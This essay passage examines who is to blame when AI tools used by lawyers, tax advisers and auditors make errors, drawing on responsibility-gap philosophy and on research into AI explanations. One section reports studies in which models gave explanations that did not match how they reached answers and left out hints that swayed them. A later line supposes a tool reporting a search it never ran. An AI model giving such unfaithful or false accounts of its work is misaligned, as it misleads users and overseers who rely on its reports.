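Even a good trial goes out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) found in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether a number was prime fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June, about what guessing would achieve, although the product's name was the same in both months. A vendor can replace the model inside a legal tool, rewrite its hidden instructions or change the database it searches, and customers may not notice. The law also changes, so a tool that gives the same answer as last year may now be wrong.

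A firm could keep a set of questions from closed files, with answers settled by its own experts, and run them through the tool again after each update. The tool would answer them in minutes, but somebody would have to read the new answers and revise the experts' answers when the law changed. Without such a routine, an adviser's belief that her tool is good at dates may be based on a version she no longer uses.

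### Asking the tool for its reasons

An adviser who has no error rates may ask the tool why it gave a particular date. The reply is new text from the same model, not a record of how the model produced the date. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the one. That explanation was sensible, but it did not match what the model had done.

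Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks more promising because the written steps can influence the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was, on average, longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the detail in an explanation was not evidence of its accuracy.

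An adviser can easily give the model a hint by accident. If she mentions her assumption that the client qualifies for a relief, her remark may influence the answer, but the model's reasoning may list several statutory grounds without mentioning the remark. Dahl and colleagues had already found that language models tend to accept false premises in legal questions.

These hints were artificial, and models do better on some other tests. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The researchers estimated that this kind of rationalisation occurred in 13% of cases for GPT-4o mini, a small model, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at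 length.

Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found that written reasoning is more informative when a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing down the steps. A worked calculation of a filing date may therefore reveal more than a sentence about why one case is more persuasive than another. All of these models are now old, and the reasoning of newer ones may be more or less informative. Many products also show users only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit further information.

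A lawyer can more easily detect the false explanations in Verma's test of citation checking, because she can read the cited page. She cannot look inside the model to compare its stated reasoning with what it did.

Even an accurate account of the model's process would not prove that the answer was right. The tool might have chosen 31 January because that date appears on most websites, and the adviser would still need to check the statute. She would do better to ask for things she can check without trusting the tool, such as the section number, the steps of the calculation and a list of the reliefs it considered. If an agent wrote the memo, she could also check the log of its searches, provided the surrounding software recorded each one as it happened. If the log showed no search for reliefs, she would have good reason to look for them herself.

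## Is it fair to hold someone responsible for what they could not understand?

Suppose the tax adviser takes every reasonable precaution. She checks all 40 claims against their sources, reads the log of the tool's searches and spends an hour looking for reliefs herself. The memo still omits a relief, and the client pays $100,000 more tax than he needed to. He can fairly ask her to explain what happened. Many clients would also be angry with her, but it is less clear that she deserves their anger.

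### Why she might not deserve blame

An argument for excusing her has five steps:

1. A person deserves blame for an error only if she had enough control to prevent it, and either knew about it or was at fault for not knowing.
2. When someone works with an opaque tool, she can lack both the control and the knowledge for a particular error, even if she is careful.
3. In that case she does not deserve blame for the error.
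4. She must answer for it anyway, because she signed the work.
5. A signer can therefore be blameless for an error that she must answer for.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that we blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that an act is not voluntary if the person was forced or did not know the particular facts. But he does not excuse ignorance that a person could have avoided. He mentions a law that doubled the penalty for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober, and says lawmakers also punish people for not knowing laws they could easily have learned. A lawyer who still doesn't know that chatbots invent cases has a similarly poor excuse.

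Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applied the conditions of control and knowledge to machines that learn. Normally, he says, the operator learns from the manufacturer's instructions what a machine will do, and by using it she "signals her acceptance" of responsibility. If she burns her house down with an ordinary candle, she is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning may do something that neither of them could predict. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody had enough control over the lift to deserve blame, and Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap.

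Unlike the lift, most AI assistants don't retrain themselves on each user's work. This difference barely weakens the argument, because the adviser still can't predict the tool's next mistake any better than the building's owner could predict the lift's. A bigger difference is that the adviser is an expert in the subject. In another of Matthias's examples, a machine diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. He rejects the idea of having an expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. But advisers use AI tools to save time on work they could do themselves, and they can check at least some of the output.

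Opacity alone is therefore not enough to establish the second step. The adviser may have no idea why her tool invented a case, but she can usually find out in a few minutes that it did. She could also understand every line of a simple printed checklist and still miss a relief that its author forgot. Whether she is to blame depends mainly on whether she had a fair chance of finding the error, and her understanding of the tool matters only if it would have improved that chance.

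### Four gaps

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that there are four problems and that Matthias described only one of them, which they call the culpability gap.

| Gap | The problem | An example from professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for a harm | The adviser, her firm and the vendor all took care, but the memo omits a relief |
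| Moral accountability | People cannot explain their own decisions to each other | An auditor cannot tell a client why a model doubled its estimate of bad debts |
| Public accountability | Officials cannot explain their decisions to the public | A benefits office cannot explain a system that consultants built for it |
| Active responsibility | People do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or cannot fulfil it | A trainee knows he should check the output but gives in to pressure to finish |

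An error can fall into one gap without falling into the others. Even if the adviser is not to blame for the missing relief, she can still tell the client what she checked and where she searched. That explains her own conduct fairly well, though she can't tell him why the tool left the relief out.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that culpability gaps are older than AI. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad result, so that no individual deserves much blame. This is known as the problem of many hands. AI adds more people, such as the model's developers and the firm's technology team, and makes it harder to work out what each contributed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can always excuse themselves will take less care, that victims will go uncompensated and that frustrated people will look for a scapegoat.

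### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human nearest to a highly automated system can absorb the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish is mainly concerned with whom the public blames rather than who is legally liable, though she expects public blame to influence legal liability.

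One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. Managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers blamed "human error", which Elish observes usually means the operator's error and not the designer's.

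Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots misunderstood the situation and had less than four and a half minutes to recover. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them. Elish explains that an autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot has worked correctly even if the handover goes badly, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

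The contracts for AI tools can have a similar effect. If the vendor tells users to verify all output, it has warned them about errors such as a wrong filing date, and any wrong date that reaches a client looks like a failure to verify. Elish gives an example of this kind of sign-off from 2015, when Tesla proposed that drivers would have to approve each automatic lane change by clicking an indicator. That click would have made the driver answerable for a decision that software had largely made.

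A partner who signs a brief usually has far more control than those pilots had. She has hours or days to look up the cases, and she can refuse to sign. She may also have helped to choose the tool, and she shares in the profit from any time it saves. If she files an invented case, it is right to blame her. The crumple zone describes her situation better if the firm has allowed her one hour to review a memo that needs six. If she then misses something subtle, the firm may be more to blame than she is, because it set the deadline.

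It fits even better when a junior was told to use the tool. He did not choose the tool or the deadline, he may not know enough to recognise the mistake, and he could damage his career by refusing. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar example of military personnel who know the law but misuse an AI weapon because they lack training and cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

In Aristotle's example, a captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm acts voluntarily, since he could have kept it, but any sensible person would have done the same. The junior's decision to use the tool is voluntary in the same limited way, and it is usually reasonable. That doesn't excuse everything he does with it. He deserves blame for lying if he tells the partner he has read cases he hasn't.

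The judge in *Lexos*, the Kansas case, treated the associate, the most junior person involved, in roughly this way by sanctioning only the four more senior lawyers.

Elish also describes a case where the operators were not blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the press blamed the computer. The operators could not have known about the fault, and investigators had spent months studying the causes before the public heard of the accidents.

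Fake citations usually come to light in a court decision that names the lawyer but often not the AI tool. That attention is mostly fair, because the lawyer could have looked the cases up. An audit partner might get the same attention for a bad valuation, with much less justification.

### Was the mistake to rely on the tool?

Perhaps the adviser's fault came earlier, when she decided to rely on the tool. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we blame him for it because he chose to drink and drive. Philosophers call this tracing, since it follows the blame back to an earlier choice. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use it to argue that a military commander who consciously deploys an unpredictable system can be culpable if the system unlawfully kills civilians.

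Tracing works well for some professional errors. The city's lead lawyer in *Withers*, for example, knew her AI tool did not cover Mississippi. She could not have predicted which cases it would invent, but she had a good reason not to rely on it there.

Tracing blame back to the choice of tool works less well if the firm imposed the tool and the adviser had no real say. The people who selected it may then be to blame for that choice, though the adviser can still be at fault for how she used the tool. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want organisations to ensure that at least one person both understands a system's limits and accepts that she may have to answer for what it does. In an advisory firm, the technology team may know where the tool fails, but the adviser who signs the memos may never see the test results. The firm could show her the results, or make a named partner answer for the choice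 of tool.

A different difficulty arises when nobody has measured how often the tool omits reliefs. The adviser may then know that she is taking a risk of unknown size, much as the commander does. But her firm has probably never measured how often its advisers miss reliefs when they research by hand. If it were always wrong to rely on an unmeasured method, she would also have been wrong to trust her own research. She still deserves some blame if she could easily have tested the tool on a dozen closed files and didn't.

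Tracing also fails if the decision to rely on the tool was a good one. Suppose advisers miss a relief in 3% of memos when they work by hand and in 2% when they use the tool and then search for an hour. An adviser who switches to the tool harms fewer clients. Two in every hundred still lose money, and one of them may be able to show that the adviser would have found his relief by hand. But she made the right decision for her clients as a group, so he cannot blame her for that decision simply because he was unlucky.

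Matthias would object to this use of error rates. He says that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, errors are still possible, so the figure does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. He is right that it cannot identify who, if anyone, is responsible for the stranded executive. But tracing requires judging whether somebody made an unreasonable choice, which is hard without some idea of how often the alternatives fail.

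Even when tracing succeeds, it justifies blame for taking the risk better than it justifies blame for the result. If 100 advisers skip the same check and the tool gets the date wrong for only one of them, all 100 were equally careless, but only that one will have to explain herself to an angry client.

### Agreeing to answer for an error

A person can also agree to answer for something she doesn't control. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby argue that the people involved in using opaque AI in healthcare should voluntarily take on some moral responsibility for things they are not strictly blameworthy for. A professional might be doing something similar when she signs off on work.

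This justifies compensation fairly easily. If I guarantee a friend's loan and he defaults, I have to pay, although I did nothing wrong. An advisory firm could likewise promise to pay the penalty whenever its memo gives a wrong filing date. The firm charges for the memo, can insure itself, and can do more than the client to prevent mistakes. These reasons for making the firm pay apply even if the adviser could not have caught the particular mistake.

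Blame is much harder to justify in this way. If I guarantee a friend's loan, I agree to take on his debt, but my agreement doesn't make it true that I wasted his money. A public reprimand is a statement that a professional behaved badly, and if she didn't, her earlier agreement doesn't make the statement accurate. She can agree to explain the error, apologise, correct it and pay for it. If she later breaks that promise by hiding the error, she deserves blame for hiding it.

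Aristotle adds that a person who does harm in ignorance acts unwillingly only if he regrets it. An adviser who felt no regret about her client's $100,000 loss would be hard to trust with the next memo, even if it was not her fault.

The agreement also has to be reasonably voluntary. A partner who knows what the tools do and shares in the profits has given something like real consent, much more than a trainee who clicked to accept the firm's AI policy on his first morning.

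Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that schemes to pay victims without proof of fault will draw attention away from preventing harm, and that rich companies can afford the payments. Suppose a firm writes 1,000 memos a year and the tool saves it $300 on each, or $300,000 in total. Ten of the memos each contain a mistake that costs the client $20,000. If all ten clients notice and the firm compensates them, it pays $200,000 and still comes out $100,000 ahead. If only five notice, the firm comes out $200,000 ahead, and the other five clients lose $100,000 between them. A promise to pay doesn't help clients who never discover the mistake, so they depend on advisers who would be ashamed of it even if nobody found out.

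### The comparison with juniors and experts

Professionals relied on other people's work long before AI. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it can be rational to believe something without having the evidence for it, if you have good reason to think that somebody else does. His examples include a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have vouched for all of it alone. On this view, an adviser who accepts a specialist's opinion on foreign tax can be acting rationally, and she would probably do worse if she insisted on working everything out for herself.

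Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, reports a related argument by Nyholm that people can be responsible for what others do under their supervision without controlling every act, so they can also be responsible for machines they supervise and direct. A partner is responsible for her juniors' memos, and by the same reasoning she can be responsible for memos that an AI tool writes.

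The comparison explains why the partner must answer, but it doesn't remove the gap. Suppose a junior says he has searched for later decisions when he hasn't, and the partner has good reason to believe him. The junior is at fault, though the partner may not be. If an AI tool reports a search that never took place, the partner may be just as blameless, but there is no junior to blame, and often nobody at the vendor will have been careless either.

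Juniors can also reduce the risk in ways that AI tools cannot. A partner can ask a junior which point was most worrying, and the junior may admit to running out of time. Juniors know they could lose their jobs, so they have a reason to take care before anyone checks their work. An AI tool has no job to lose, and the reasons it gives for an answer may not match how it produced the answer.

Some of these differences are easy to exaggerate. Lawyers rely on textbooks without ever asking the authors anything. A textbook does have a named author and many readers who may report its mistakes, while the adviser may be the only person who reads her tool's draft. But a firm can test a tool with 300 questions, more than most juniors would agree to answer.

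Trust in a colleague was never a complete excuse. In *Mata*, the court fined Peter LoDuca even though he had long trusted his colleague.

### Does the gap exist, and is it always bad?

*Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, a survey of the debate, divides philosophers into three groups. The first thinks the problem is a confusion, the second accepts that responsibility gaps exist but sees little need for concern, and the third thinks we should be concerned.

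*There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (Tigard, 2020) belongs to the first group. As Danaher summarises the argument, there is no gap if we can trace the harm to a responsible human. If we cannot, and a machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed. More controversially, Tigard also suggests that we might hold some machines responsible in some ways.

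The first part of Tigard's argument agrees with the case for excusing the adviser over the missing relief. If she was careful and nobody else was careless, no one deserves blame. Tigard refuses to call this a gap, much as we wouldn't look for a culprit if lightning struck the client's house. This is a useful warning against finding a scapegoat. But people built, sold and profited from the tool, so the comparison with lightning is imperfect. Even if none of them deserves blame, the client can reasonably ask who should bear the loss and what they will do to prevent another.

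According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Simpson and Müller accept that there will be gaps in responsibility but think society can tolerate them. We accept that bridges sometimes collapse despite reasonable precautions, as long as engineers keep the risk as low as is technologically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we have not yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. They also don't want to leave the decision to technical experts, who may honestly believe they did enough when the public would disagree. In medical negligence, they note, courts have become less willing to let the profession set its own standard. Lawyers and accountants who decide how much checking of AI output is enough also have a conflict of interest, because checking takes time they could spend on other work.

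Danaher goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. He starts from tragic choices, in which a person has two serious obligations and can fulfil only one. A doctor with two dying patients and the resources to save one will fail somebody whatever she does. She can persuade herself that the choice was easy, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the guilt. Handing it to another person usually just moves the burden, but handing it to a machine could remove some of it, provided we don't then look for a human to blame.

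Danaher claims only that this is sometimes good, and adds that some machines could make the burden heavier. For example, a consultant might have to recommend which of two hospitals should close. If both have an equally strong claim to stay open, a model could make the choice and spare her some of the guilt. But the patients of the closed hospital would still want a person to explain why theirs was chosen. Executives also hired consultants to share the blame for closures long before they could use chatbots.

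Most errors that worry clients don't involve tragic choices. A filing date is either right or wrong, and an adviser can look it up without betraying one duty to fulfil another. Danaher's argument therefore gives a client no reason to welcome a responsibility gap if his adviser gets the date wrong.

### Three errors

The main positions are easier to compare when applied to particular errors.

| | An invented citation | A missed authority | A valuation from a model the firm required |
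|---|---|---|---|
| Control and knowledge | The signer is to blame | She is to blame if a careful search would have found it | She is to blame if she ignored signs that it was wrong |
| The earlier choice to rely | Adds little, since she could have checked afterwards | Matters if the tool was known to be weak in this field | Points to the people who chose the model |
| Agreeing to answer | She explains and the firm pays | The firm might pay even if she took care | Depends on what the firm promised |
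| Comparison with juniors | She would be to blame for a junior's invention too | A junior might share the blame | Resembles reliance on an expert she cannot question |

Under each of these positions, a lawyer who signs a brief containing invented citations is responsible if she didn't look up the cases. She could have found the error and had good reason to check. The language model's opacity doesn't excuse her, because she can search for a case by name without understanding how the model works. Nor is this one of Tigard's cases in which nobody deserves blame. Elish's crumple zone would apply only if the person signing had no real chance to check, as when a junior lawyer gets the brief from senior colleagues ten minutes before the deadline.

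Suppose a lawyer's memo leaves out an appeal decision that would have changed the advice. If it is the leading case, she should have known it or found it, and she deserves blame whether or not she used a tool. If it is an obscure decision that most careful lawyers would have missed, she doesn't deserve blame. Situations in between are harder to judge, such as when she would normally have found the decision by hand but stopped looking because the tool's draft seemed complete. I would blame her for that if she knew that such drafts often have gaps, but rather less than for citing a case in a court filing without looking it up.

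If blame requires control and knowledge, she did nothing wrong in the case of the obscure decision. A client who thinks her signature was a promise to answer for the whole memo might still expect her firm to refund the fee or share the loss. Negligence law generally doesn't require this if she took proper care. The firm could promise it in the contract for a higher fee, which some clients would probably pay.

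Suppose an audit firm requires its partners to use a particular model to estimate how much of the money owed to a client will never be paid. The model estimates £4 million, but the customers eventually fail to pay £9 million. The partner did not choose the model and could not see how it weighed the customers' records. She could have refused to sign, but a partner who refused to sign every audit that used the firm's standard model would soon lose her position.

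She still had some control. She could have asked what data the model learned from, compared its earlier estimates with what customers later failed to pay, or made a rough estimate of her own. If she saw that the model had been wrong for three years and signed anyway, she deserves blame. If its record was good and nothing about this client looked unusual, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

In that case tracing leads to the people who chose the model. If they knew that it had learned only from boom years and didn't tell the partners, they would deserve most of the blame, and a firm that punished only the partner would be using her as a moral crumple zone. But if they tested the model carefully and an unprecedented recession made it fail, there may be nobody to blame. Tigard would say we should stop looking for someone to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would still want the firm to explain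 what happened and to make sure that next time somebody understands the model's limits and answers for them.

The partner also promises less by signing here. An audit report offers reasonable assurance about the accounts, not a guarantee that customers will pay their debts. An investor who lost money could not fairly say that the partner had agreed to bear all the loss, but he could expect her to explain how she tested the estimate.

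The junior who ran the model has the best excuse, because he followed an instruction and had no say in choosing it or in the conclusion. He would deserve some blame if he noticed that the estimate looked far too low and kept quiet. The firm would deserve more if it had taught him that juniors who question the model don't get promoted.
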